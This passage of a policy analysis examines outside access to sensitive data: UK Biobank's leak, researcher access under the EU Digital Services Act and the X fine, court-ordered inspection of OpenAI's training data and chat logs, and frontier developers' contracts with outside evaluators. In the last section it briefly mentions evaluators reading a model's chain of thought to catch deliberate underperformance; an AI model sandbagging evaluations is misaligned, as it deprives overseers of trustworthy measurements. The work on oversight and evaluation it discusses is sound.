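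These arrangements create an obvious conflict of interest. The committee praised crisis procedures that Taylor's own information governance committee had put in place, and it examined an access system that Ferguson helped to run. Even so, it published the figure of 700 institutions, criticised the delays in telling the board and participants, and included the expert's view that UK Biobank might have missed the listings. Insiders can also work quickly, and this group finished in under six weeks. But an outside investigator would have been freer to ask why the board let the platform run for almost two years without an output check. The committee records the history of that decision but does not assign responsibility for it.

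An independent committee would have faced the same lack of evidence. The committee acknowledged that it relied heavily on what the hospitals and lead researchers told it and had little chance to verify their accounts. UK Biobank likewise had to take a hospital's word that a student had deleted the data. The committee could not establish who the sellers were, what they wanted or who stood to benefit. UK Biobank had obtained the platform's activity logs back to mid-2024, but it had only begun to review them, and they may be incomplete.

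### UK Biobank's defence

The first of UK Biobank's three main defences is that researchers never receive names, addresses or NHS numbers. Leaving these out reduces the harm, since a buyer would need effort and other information to identify anyone. But after the *Guardian*'s test, it is not a reason to treat a leaked file as harmless.

UK Biobank also believes that nobody bought the data. The UK government's *Oral statement to Parliament* relays the marketplace's view that no sales took place. But Xianyu does not deliver data itself. Sellers use other channels such as cloud storage, so a buyer and seller who met on the site could have completed a deal elsewhere. At least one seller did hand over records, because UK Biobank's monitoring company obtained some. The researcher in Beijing seems to have obtained others. The committee does not explain whether either paid. There is no evidence of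 a sale to an outsider, but UK Biobank has limited ability to rule one out.

Third, the research is valuable. Scientists have published more than 18,000 papers using UK Biobank's data, on cancer, heart disease, dementia and many other subjects. John Danesh, a Cambridge epidemiologist who sits on UK Biobank's access committee, told the Science Media Centre that restrictions delay discoveries and that these delays are "rarely visible". Thomas warned that some work on medical images would stop if researchers had to do it on the platform, because the models take months to develop and run.

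This is a good argument for continuing to share the data, but a weaker defence of how UK Biobank shared it, since most researchers could work just as well if someone checked their results before export. The participants seem to have accepted much of the case for research. By 22 May, 158 of the about 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing. An earlier story about researchers in China had led to 166 withdrawals.

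The government has since tightened its expectations. In July 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care issued *Safeguarding UK human genomic data*, guidance on how organisations should make this data available to approved users.

### Audits, self-reports and code sent to the data

A count of breaches means little without the number of users and some indication of how thoroughly the scheme checked for breaches. Other health data schemes check in different ways.

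NHS England supplies patient records to universities, companies and public bodies. It audits some of these recipients against their data sharing agreements and publishes the reports. The proportion of audited recipients found in breach applies to all recipients only if the auditors choose whom to audit at random. If they choose recipients they suspect of breaches, they will find more breaches per audit but learn less about the other recipients.

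UK Biobank must also choose between random and risk-based audits of its 700 institutions. If it visited 50 of them at random and found leftover data at ten, it could estimate that about 140 of the 700 still held copies. The committee recommended audits based on risk, which should recover more data but would not support such an estimate. It would be better to do both, choosing some institutions at random just as the regulator in Gujarat back-checked a random share of auditors' visits.

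The US National Institutes of Health runs dbGaP, a database of genetic and health data, and publishes information about rule violations. The violation rate is usually calculated as a share of approved access requests. Researchers have to report incidents themselves, so a low rate could mean that they behave well or that they fail to notice or admit their mistakes. UK Biobank's experience is a reason for caution about self-reporting, because in both cases where someone confessed to exporting data, the hospital confirmed it only after UK Biobank wrote to ask.

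OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English health records, relies less on researchers' honesty. Researchers write their code using made-up data and submit it. The platform runs the code on the real records, which the researchers never see, and staff check the results before release. The platform also keeps a public log of the code it runs. Rocher told the Science Media Centre that this approach goes further than the committee's recommendations. Someone who borrowed a colleague's account could submit code but could not browse or copy a table of patients. Staff would still have to catch any code written to slip individual records into the results.

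Patient records stay where they are, so there are no downloaded copies to track down afterwards. However, researchers can't look through the data for things they did not expect, and work like Thomas's would be difficult. Anthropic's 2026 pilot had a similar drawback.

The people who run OpenSAFELY usually have little stake in whether a drug works, but an AI developer that runs an auditor's code on its own logs has a large stake in the result.

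## Researcher access to platform data under voluntary schemes and EU law

UK Biobank lost control of its data because some recipients broke the rules. When the terms for sharing social media data are broken, the company that holds the data is usually responsible. These companies have less reason than UK Biobank to help researchers, since research on their records may show that their products spread false news or harm teenagers. Researchers may also be unable to tell when a company has given them only part of the data it promised.

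### Schemes that depended on goodwill

Social Science One began in 2018, soon after news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Its founders, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford, wanted academics to have access to Facebook's data without Facebook controlling their findings. Facebook would supply the data, charitable foundations would pay for the research, and Facebook would have no right to approve papers before publication.

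Facebook took until February 2020 to release the main dataset, which covered about 38 million web addresses shared on the site and included counts of how many users had seen or clicked on each one. In 2021, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the figures did not match a report Facebook had just published about its most-viewed content. Facebook then admitted that the dataset left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it could not estimate. It apologised and blamed a technical error.

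The missing half of users probably differed from the rest, because people who give no sign of their politics tend to be less interested in politics. If the users in the dataset saw 20 links a month to unreliable news sites and the missing users saw 4, a researcher would report an average of 20 when the true average was 12. Researchers had used the data for a year and a half before Giglietto found the error, and he found it only because Facebook had published other data to compare it with.

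In a second project, outside academics worked with Meta, Facebook's parent company, to study the 2020 US election. Meta's staff handled the raw data, while the lead academics had the final say over the papers. In one experiment, the researchers replaced users' usual algorithmically ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. After three months, the change had not measurably affected these users' political polarisation, but they had seen more content from untrustworthy sources.

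In 2024, another group of researchers objected that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm during the experiment to show less unreliable news. The comparison group therefore saw less of it than usual, and the ordinary algorithm might have looked worse. Facebook had publicly discussed emergency measures around the election, so the dispute is partly about what counts as disclosure. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, a commentary by researchers involved in EU policy, uses the case to show how undisclosed changes can bias research that a platform helps to run. Michael Wagner, the project's invited observer, trusted the results but described the arrangement as "independence by permission".

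A company can also end access. CrowdTangle was a Meta tool that showed how public posts spread, and researchers relied on it to study misinformation. Meta closed it in August 2024, a few months before the US presidential election. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* (Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux, 2025) notes that critics consider its replacement inferior in many ways. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research interface in 2023, according to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026). Halil and colleagues put the price of X's top access tier at about $42,000 a month. Neither company had to break an agreement to do this, because researchers had no right to the data.

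### Two routes under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act created a legal right for researchers to access platform data. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must help people understand what the Act calls systemic risks, which include illegal content and harm to elections, children or mental health. It can also examine whether a company's measures against those risks work.

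Article 40 gives researchers one route to data that anyone can see on a service and another to data that the company keeps private. A researcher whom a regulator has approved to access the private data is called a vetted researcher.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Public posts and comments | Records of what the service recommended to users; internal documents |
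| Who can apply | Researchers without commercial interests, including those at non-profits | Researchers who also belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge |
| Who decides | The platform | A national regulator |
| In force since | 2023 | October 2025 |

The public route is quicker in principle, since the platform must provide the data "without undue delay", but the platform decides who qualifies. The vetted route takes that decision away from the platform, which can still contest what data it has to hand over.

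### How a request for non-public data works

Suppose a team at a university in Lyon wants to know how often a video app recommends extreme dieting videos to 14-year-olds. Public posts would show which videos exist but not who saw them, so the team needs the app's private records. The company's EU headquarters is in Dublin. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) and *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, the request would go roughly as follows.

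1. **Application.** The team applies through an EU website. It describes the data it needs, its funding and its security measures, and explains why the project needs that much data for that long. It can apply to the French regulator or directly to the Irish one, which accepts documents only in English or Irish.
2. **Vetting.** If the team applies in France, the French regulator makes an initial assessment and sends it to Dublin. The Irish regulator makes the decision because the company is based there. It has 80 working days from submission, or about 16 weeks, but can take longer if it explains why.
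3. **Reasoned request.** If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal demand that specifies the data and how to provide it. It also publishes a summary, so other researchers can see what the team asked for.
4. **Amendment.** The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that providing it would expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to meet the team's needs, and the regulator has 15 days to decide.
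5. **Dispute.** The company can ask for mediation, but the outcome does not bind the regulator, who can also stop the mediation if it drags on. A company that thinks the team should get nothing at all may have to appeal under Irish broadcasting law as soon as it receives the request, as the law firm Matheson points out in Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*.
6. **Delivery.** The company either sends the data to the team or lets the team analyse it in a secure research environment. The regulator chooses the method according to how sensitive the data is. It can later withdraw access if the team no longer meets the conditions.

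The rules restrict several ways a company might obstruct research. Its commercial interests may justify stricter security but not an automatic refusal. The company may not limit which software researchers use or make them delete data, unless the regulator's request provides for it. But either the company or a third party may run the secure environment, and if the company runs it, researchers may worry that it can see which questions they are asking. Evaluators who work on an AI developer's laptops might have the same worry.

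Under the procedure, the team also has to ask for specific data without knowing what the company collects. Platforms are supposed to publish data catalogues, which should cover the risks the platforms themselves have identified. If the video app never identified dieting videos as a risk, the relevant records might not be in its catalogue. The team could still ask for them, but would have to guess that they exist.

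Nor does the Act define "data". A summary of *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) reports that platforms interpret the word narrowly, as ready-made sets of anonymous totals. The Lyon team might then receive a weekly count of dieting videos watched by all teenagers, which would not show whether the app kept recommending them to the same child. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025) interprets the access route as covering individual recommendation histories. This is the better reading, since many of the risks the Act lists depend on what particular people see.

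The steps do not include a check that the data is complete. If the company accidentally left out half its users, as Facebook did, the researchers would have to notice this themselves. With public data, they can compare what the company provides with what they collect from the site, but they may have nothing to compare private records with. A regulator could ask the company for a few simple counts from its live systems and compare them with the same counts in the researchers' copy.

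### The first year of vetted access

Halil and colleagues tried the vetted route before it was fully open, sending data requests about illegal content to the regulators of all 27 member states between March and June 2024. Six requests concerned a platform based in the regulator's own country, such as Zalando in Germany, and the other 21 concerned Wikipedia, which had no EU base at the time. They obtained no meaningful data. Authorities repeatedly delayed the process, and one rejected a request because it was not in the national language.

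Their results are weak evidence about how the system works now. The Commission had not yet adopted the detailed rules, so regulators had some excuse for delay, and 21 near-identical letters about Wikipedia were not a typical workload. The Commission had planned to adopt the rules in early 2024 but did so only in July 2025, and applications opened on 29 October 2025.

By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing all of them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for social media data, and some concerned AI features. Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) quotes a Commission official who confirmed that no researcher had yet obtained data but thought the process was improving.

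An application submitted on the first day should have had an answer by late February. One submitted in early January should have had an answer by the roundtable, unless the regulator extended the deadline. Around mid-year, Matheson reported that the Irish regulator had still not sent any company a reasoned request and had reportedly rejected one application.

As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed case of a vetted researcher receiving data. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reported in September that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. AlgorithmWatch wants to know whether these summaries take readers away from news sites. It may only have applied for access, but if it has received Google's data, this would be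 the first known case.

Ireland is the main bottleneck because most of the large platforms have their EU headquarters there. In spring 2025, its regulator surveyed 116 researchers about their needs, how ready they were to apply and the obstacles they faced. A year later, all EU regulators together had received fewer than half that many applications. One application can cover a whole team, so the comparison is rough, but many interested researchers have probably not applied.

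Cost may be one reason. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, which draws on an 18-month pilot, describes a circular problem in which researchers need data to win a grant but need money to pursue the data. The paper also reports that some platforms had hinted at legal action against researchers and non-profits. University data protection officers and regulators used different terms and had different expectations, which delayed the first requests. A large university with its own lawyers can handle these obstacles better than a doctoral student can.

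There is little evidence yet of how companies behave once they receive a formal request. The delays up to mid-2026 came mainly from regulators, who could reduce them by publishing approved applications as models and adding staff at the Irish regulator.

### The fine against X

The public route has been open longer and has produced the first real test of enforcement. Seiling and colleagues describe inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor-quality data across platforms. X was an extreme case. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports the Commission's finding that X accepted only 4.7% of requests.

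In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking several of the Act's transparency rules. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) attributes €40 million of the fine to researcher access. X had interpreted the eligibility rules too strictly, handled applications badly and set tight limits on how much data researchers could collect. It had also used its contract terms to stop them from scraping, or automatically collecting, public posts. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) points out that anyone could get equivalent access by paying X $5,000 a month.

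The decision also clarified the law for other platforms. X had turned down researchers who could not prove that the data would be useful only for studying systemic risks. *Digital Services Act*, an article on the German news site Netzpolitik, compares this to proving that flour, butter and eggs can make only one kind of cake. The Commission rejected X's demand. Taking more than two months to process an application counts as undue delay. Researchers who meet the conditions may scrape public data without asking first, and can use it to check the data a platform supplies.

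Researchers learned these details because the US House Judiciary Committee, whose Republican leaders regard the Act as censorship, published the decision in January 2026, before the Commission had. Alaphilippe, whose organisation had asked for the document, writes in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (2026) that the Commission feared publication might make companies less willing to cooperate. That concern is reasonable during an investigation, but withholding the decision makes it harder for researchers to insist on their rights under it.

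In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the problems. X promised free access, faster screening of applications, and new terms that allow eligible researchers to scrape. It has six months to make the changes, and an outside audit will then check them. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission clarified several points in response and accepted the plan anyway. It did not specify in its announcement who will choose the auditor, which was a central problem in Gujarat's pollution audits.

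The deadline is in January 2027, more than three years after the duty to share public data took effect. The case took about two years to reach a fine. Access this late is of little use to a researcher studying an election.

Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, worries that X may be doing just enough to avoid further penalties. He notes that the published promises are vague about how the new screening will work, and proposes that researchers apply and see what happens. A tracker run by LK Seiling, a co-author of the Weizenbaum Institute paper on Article 40, already collects platforms' replies. None of the recorded applications to X led directly to access, and some applicants had to answer repeated rounds of what looked like standard questions. If enough researchers report their results, including how long X took, they could use the tracker to test the remedies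 independently of X's audit.

### Going to court

Researchers can sue platforms for data access without waiting for the Commission to act. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International free use of its public data until the end of June, without limits on quantity. The group wanted to study risks around Hungary's elections. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues explain that the court recognised data access as a right that individual researchers can enforce, and that they can sue in the country where they are based.

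This was much faster than the Commission's case, but it helped only one organisation for a few months. The same group had lost an earlier case over research on Germany's elections because the court thought the group had waited too long to sue. German courts may refuse an urgent order if an applicant waits more than a month or two after learning of the problem. A researcher who spends that time answering a platform's follow-up questions could therefore miss the chance to get the data in time. Most research teams also lack the legal support that a civil rights organisation gave this group.

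### Unfinished cases against other platforms

AliExpress, the Chinese shopping site, settled the Commission's concerns about researcher access by making promises, without a fine on that point. In June 2025, the Commission made those promises legally binding, so AliExpress could face a penalty for breaking them.

In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also made it too hard for researchers to get public data. Meta disagreed, saying it had already changed its tools. According to Castanet's *EU accuses Meta and TikTok of breaching transparency rules*, TikTok argued that the Act's demands conflict with EU privacy law and asked regulators to explain how to obey both. TikTok's argument has some force, because even a public post can reveal someone's health or religion. But the Act already requires researchers to protect personal data, so privacy law seems a better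 reason to handle the data carefully than to make it hard to get.

There is no sign of a final decision against either company on researcher access. On 30 November 2026, Meta made binding commitments on how users report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions. Both issues had been part of the same preliminary findings, but the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* does not mention researcher access. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* lists the parts of the investigation that continue. They include Meta's lack of a tool for monitoring elections in real time, the gap that CrowdTangle left, but not the finding on researcher access. It is therefore unclear whether the Commission is still pursuing that finding.

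The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, so the main problem is slow enforcement rather than weak legal powers. A company can still gain from delay if it expects an investigation to take years and then gets months more to comply. The Commission could change this by setting short deadlines for individual requests and imposing daily penalties when a company misses them.

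### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. It is the first AI chatbot designated under the Act, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, three and a half times the threshold for designation. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include yearly outside audits and access for researchers.

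Vetted researchers will then be able to request developer data from OpenAI that no law had previously entitled them to. They could ask for records of which news sites ChatGPT cites when people ask about an election. A team studying mental health could ask how the chatbot replied to users who mentioned suicide, and for OpenAI's tests of whether a new safeguard improved those replies. Until now, researchers like Moore and colleagues have had to get such conversations from volunteers, or wait for a developer to offer a pilot, as Anthropic did.

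Researchers' access to ChatGPT conversations may depend on how EU law treats the chat function. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web, and it based the designation on search. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages. They think the chat function could still count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must assess. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission also expects to examine related systems "where applicable", which leaves open whether the chat function is one of them.

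The distinction matters for research on harm because someone who spends a night telling a chatbot about a delusion may never trigger a web search. If the Act covers only ChatGPT's search function, researchers could study how it cites newspapers but not the conversations that have led to lawsuits. Including the chat function seems more sensible, because users see one product and can move between search and chat without noticing.

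The public route will probably yield much less, since ChatGPT has no public feed and most conversations are private. Researchers might argue that anyone can see ChatGPT's answers, so they are allowed to send it large numbers of automated questions. But the X decision concerned posts that were already on the site, whereas ChatGPT writes each answer on request.

Even a broad reading of Article 40 would leave out much of what a safety auditor needs, because the article is about the risks a service poses to people in the EU. An auditor would struggle to use it to obtain the weights of an unreleased model, or logs of how OpenAI's internal agents behaved. A vetted researcher also has to propose a defined project and wait for approval, which does not suit an investigation that changes direction with each discovery.

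The Irish regulator, which supervises ChatGPT together with the Commission, would decide on these requests. If a team applied in early January 2027 and the regulator met its deadline, OpenAI would receive a request around the end of April. If OpenAI then asked for an amendment, the team could not expect data before about June.

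## Court-ordered inspection of training data and chat logs

News publishers suing OpenAI have 20 million ChatGPT conversations because a US court ordered the company to hand them over. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles, and authors and other publishers brought similar suits. The federal court in Manhattan is handling 16 of the suits together. Judge Sidney Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang manages disputes over evidence.

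In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant material from the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. The publishers wanted the training data, to find out how many of their articles OpenAI had used. They also wanted chat logs, to find out how often ChatGPT repeats those articles to users.

### The inspection room

In 2024, OpenAI agreed for the first time to let outsiders view its training data, under a deal with lawyers for several authors, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates. Futurism reported that they could read the data only in a secure room at the company's San Francisco headquarters, on a computer with no internet connection. They could take notes but could not copy the data.

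Microsoft and the publishers agreed on similar rules for the data Microsoft had used in the later stages of training OpenAI's models. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) sets them out:

- Who may enter: lawyers and experts who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Microsoft gets their names five business days before their first visit. They show photo identification and sign in and out.
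- Machines: a secured laptop supplied by Microsoft. Visitors can request extra software a week ahead, and Microsoft may not unreasonably refuse. Phones, cameras and drives stay outside.
- Notes: visitors type them on a separate computer and take them away each evening under supervision. They may record which files they found and how many matches a search produced, but may not copy the data itself.
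- Copies: visitors save any extracts they need for court papers in a "Print Request" folder. Microsoft has seven business days to supply them or object. If the two sides can't agree, the judge decides.
- Monitoring: Microsoft may watch from outside the room, and only to prevent copying.

A protective order, which sets the court's confidentiality rules for the case, covers everything the visitors see. The data and the visitors' notes are for "attorneys' eyes only", so the visitors may share them only with people the order authorises. The Southern District of New York's *Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), which applies to the authors' cases, reserves that label for material whose disclosure would create a substantial risk of serious harm.

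The print request works much like an output check in a secure research environment, except that the company under inspection does the checking. Visitors can appeal to a judge, and without that option the company's role would be a serious weakness.

Courts sometimes order developers to produce training data rather than limit inspection to a secure room. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes an order that required another AI developer to produce a training dataset under a security protocol, which the parties had to file under seal.

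### The lost search work

OpenAI gave the publishers two virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, for searching its training data. From 1 November 2024, the publishers' lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours searching the data. On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the erased data but not the way the publishers had organised it, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit*. MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe* reported that the publishers told the court they had "no reason to believe" the erasure was intentional.

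OpenAI blames the Times in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. It says the Times had requested a change to the machine's setup, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive. OpenAI argues that the Times should not have been storing its searches there and only had to run them again.

Both sides accept that the folder structure was lost, but they disagree about who was at fault and how much the loss mattered. The training data survived, as OpenAI says, but search results are poor evidence if nobody can tell which search produced which file. The underlying problem was that the company under inspection controlled the only machine holding the inspectors' work. Rules against taking copies out of the room make it hard to keep a backup elsewhere, though a neutral third party could hold an encrypted one.

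In a later motion, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) also complain of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of the inspection. After the erasure, they spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

### Keeping chats that users had deleted

In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting chat logs. Wang asked OpenAI to suppose that someone had used ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, then heard about the lawsuit and deleted the chats. According to the Southern District of New York's *Order* (2025) of 16 May, OpenAI did not address this scenario in its letter to the court.

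Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May had already required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI called the demand an overreach based on speculation. The objection had some merit, because the order prevented a very large number of people, few of whom had any connection to the case, from deleting their private chats. In October, the two sides agreed to end the continuing duty, with some exceptions, in a *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025).

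Wang's worry could be tested by comparing deleted chats with retained ones, and the Southern District of New York's *Order re: Conversation Data Sampling* (2025) sets out a plan to compare samples of each. OpenAI carried out a sampling exercise, but the findings are redacted in the public version of the publishers' motion.

### Twenty million conversations

According to an objection OpenAI (2025) filed with the court, the publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The sample covered consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024.

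The sample had to be large because relevant chats are rare. The publishers and their expert estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations involved their work, so a sample of 20 million would contain only about 200 to 1,200 relevant conversations.

OpenAI used software to remove names, contact details, identifying numbers and passwords from the sample. It then proposed to hand over only the chats that contained agreed search terms or shared a run of words with one of the publishers' works. For the rest, it would supply labels describing how people had used ChatGPT. The publishers wanted all 20 million chats. In a letter to Wang, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called the company's concern for privacy a pretext.

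OpenAI mainly objected that its software left in private information that did not identify anyone, such as medical details or a trading strategy. It added that people can sometimes be identified anyway. In 2006, AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them. OpenAI also complained of a double standard, since Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its staff's AI chats.

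Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November 2025, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. Jones Walker's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains their reasons. Chats that reproduce articles are relevant to the publishers' claims, and the others to OpenAI's defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission, because they may show whether ChatGPT competes with news sites. The judges accepted that users' privacy interests were "sincere", but thought three safeguards were enough: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein found it different because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily submitted their messages to the company.

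The publishers had good reason to want more than the matching chats, since a search for shared wording would miss a paraphrased article. Checking how much the search missed would take a large sample, but one far smaller than 20 million chats. If the publishers examined 300,000 random chats that the search had passed over and found nothing relevant, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the passed-over chats were relevant. The court could probably have met most of the publishers' needs, and exposed far fewer people, by ordering only the matching chats and a large random sample of the rest.

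Wang had also cited music publishers' California lawsuit against Anthropic, in which Anthropic offered five million prompts and answers without filtering them for relevance. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) replied that the California judge never had to decide whether such a broad handover was justified, because Anthropic had volunteered it. This objection is fair, and a single prompt and answer also usually reveals less about someone than a whole conversation does.

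### What OpenAI delivered

OpenAI produced the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per conversation. It had added layers to its usual redaction software. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a more readable version on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI replaced about 9% of the conversations the publishers had selected for the sample, more than a million because it had deleted the originals and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The publishers argue that the replacements left too few chats in which ChatGPT had looked up news articles online.

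The publishers also accuse OpenAI of hiding its ability to search its data. In September 2024, the company told the court that it had no tools for searching its training data efficiently, and it later made similar statements about chat logs. In January 2026, the publishers questioned an OpenAI employee under oath. Wang found that the company's objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning and ordered a second session. The publishers say the employee then admitted that OpenAI could search chat logs. They also say that by June 2023 an internal project called Giraffe had collected 78 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

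In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more logs, Bloomberg Law reported in *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers' motion describes two collections, of 78 million and 10 million. In May, OpenAI told the publishers that since April 2025 the larger collection had been on the machine they used to inspect training data, so they could apparently have opened it themselves during the months they spent demanding it.

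In July, the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI by barring it from relying on the 20 million chats and by finding that the logs contain, or would have contained, substantial copying of their work. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies breaking the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search. The company also defended the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it had spent on discovery, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

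Much of the publishers' account is therefore still allegation, though Wang's criticisms of the redactions and the questioning are on the record. In February, she also said there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied with her preservation order. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a ruling on sanctions. The publishers were also still waiting for a decision on whether they could win without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

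### What the public can read

In September 2026, the court unsealed a brief from the publishers that quoted internal OpenAI messages. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’* reports that ChatGPT's head had called the company's products "largely substitutive" for publishers' work. An employee told OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about "a hack to get around nytimes paywall", and Brockman replied "ah nice". Wang has also ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of Brockman's journal. A voluntary auditor would be very unlikely to see material like this.

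The public can read only the quotations that one side chose. Many of the documents behind them remain sealed or redacted at the companies' request, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping ‘the largest theft of labor’*. The protective order covers the chats, and OpenAI limits copying and printing even for people allowed to read them. The public version of the sanctions motion also omits how many conversations OpenAI deleted and much of what OpenAI's own searches found.

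### Compelled and voluntary access

A court can punish a company that withholds evidence. If a judge finds that a company destroyed records to keep them from its opponent, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the records would have hurt the company's case. An evaluator who relies on a company's voluntary cooperation can only complain or end the evaluation if the company provides unreadable logs.

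A lawsuit also gives the outsider a strong motive to keep looking. The publishers pursued Giraffe for about two years after the name appeared in a list of search terms that OpenAI had emailed them. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has less reason to persist. Defendants can scrutinize the plaintiffs' evidence as well. OpenAI says it showed that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded a key study without disclosing it, and that the plaintiffs then withdrew the study.

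A judge can also settle disputes about scope, whereas in a voluntary audit the developer usually makes the final decision. The dispute over whether OpenAI had to produce all 20 million chats lasted less than three months, from the publishers' motion to Stein's decision.

But discovery as a whole is too slow for a safety auditor checking a model before release. The publishers first asked for chat logs in May 2024 and did not get a readable sample until January 2026, when the newest conversations in it were 14 months old.

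The publishers' experts are also looking for copied articles, not safety problems. If one of them found a chat in which ChatGPT encouraged a violent plan, the protective order would prevent them from publishing it. States have begun to sue AI developers over safety, but confidentiality rules could limit what the public learns from those cases too.

A voluntary audit contract could replicate some of the court's powers by naming an independent arbitrator to settle disputes over scope within days and requiring the developer to stop deleting relevant records as soon as the audit begins. The developer would have to agree to both terms before anyone knew what the records contained.

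## What frontier developers have promised and granted to outside evaluators

Evaluators who work with a developer voluntarily have no judge to appeal to, so what they can see and publish depends mostly on the contract they sign. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access the companies' own employees have, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. These agreements allow deeper access than ordinary testing contracts, but not as deep as OpenAI promised, and OpenAI still makes the final decision about much of what the evaluators see.

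### The ordinary contract

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work on its models. Some organisations run their own tests, such as checking whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Others review the company's methods. Experts try a model on tasks from their own field and score how useful its guidance is.

Reviewing a developer's methods makes sense when outsiders can't easily repeat its experiment. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI estimated what a malicious user could achieve with it by retraining it to be as dangerous as possible. Outside reviewers examined the method and the test records over several weeks. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

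OpenAI gives organisations that run their own tests early versions of the model, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and a selection of its own results. Several could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, which can reveal deliberate underperformance. Where necessary, OpenAI agrees not to keep the data from the tests, though the testers have to trust it to comply.

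OpenAI also published extracts from its contracts. The evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement and may publish its research only if OpenAI approves the text in writing. OpenAI says it checks for confidential information and factual accuracy, but the extract does not limit OpenAI to those grounds for refusing approval. By contrast, Facebook gave up the right to approve papers when it shared data through Social Science One.

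The definition of confidential information is broad, covering the terms of the contract, the work the evaluator produces under it, and the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the date the evaluator wants to publish.

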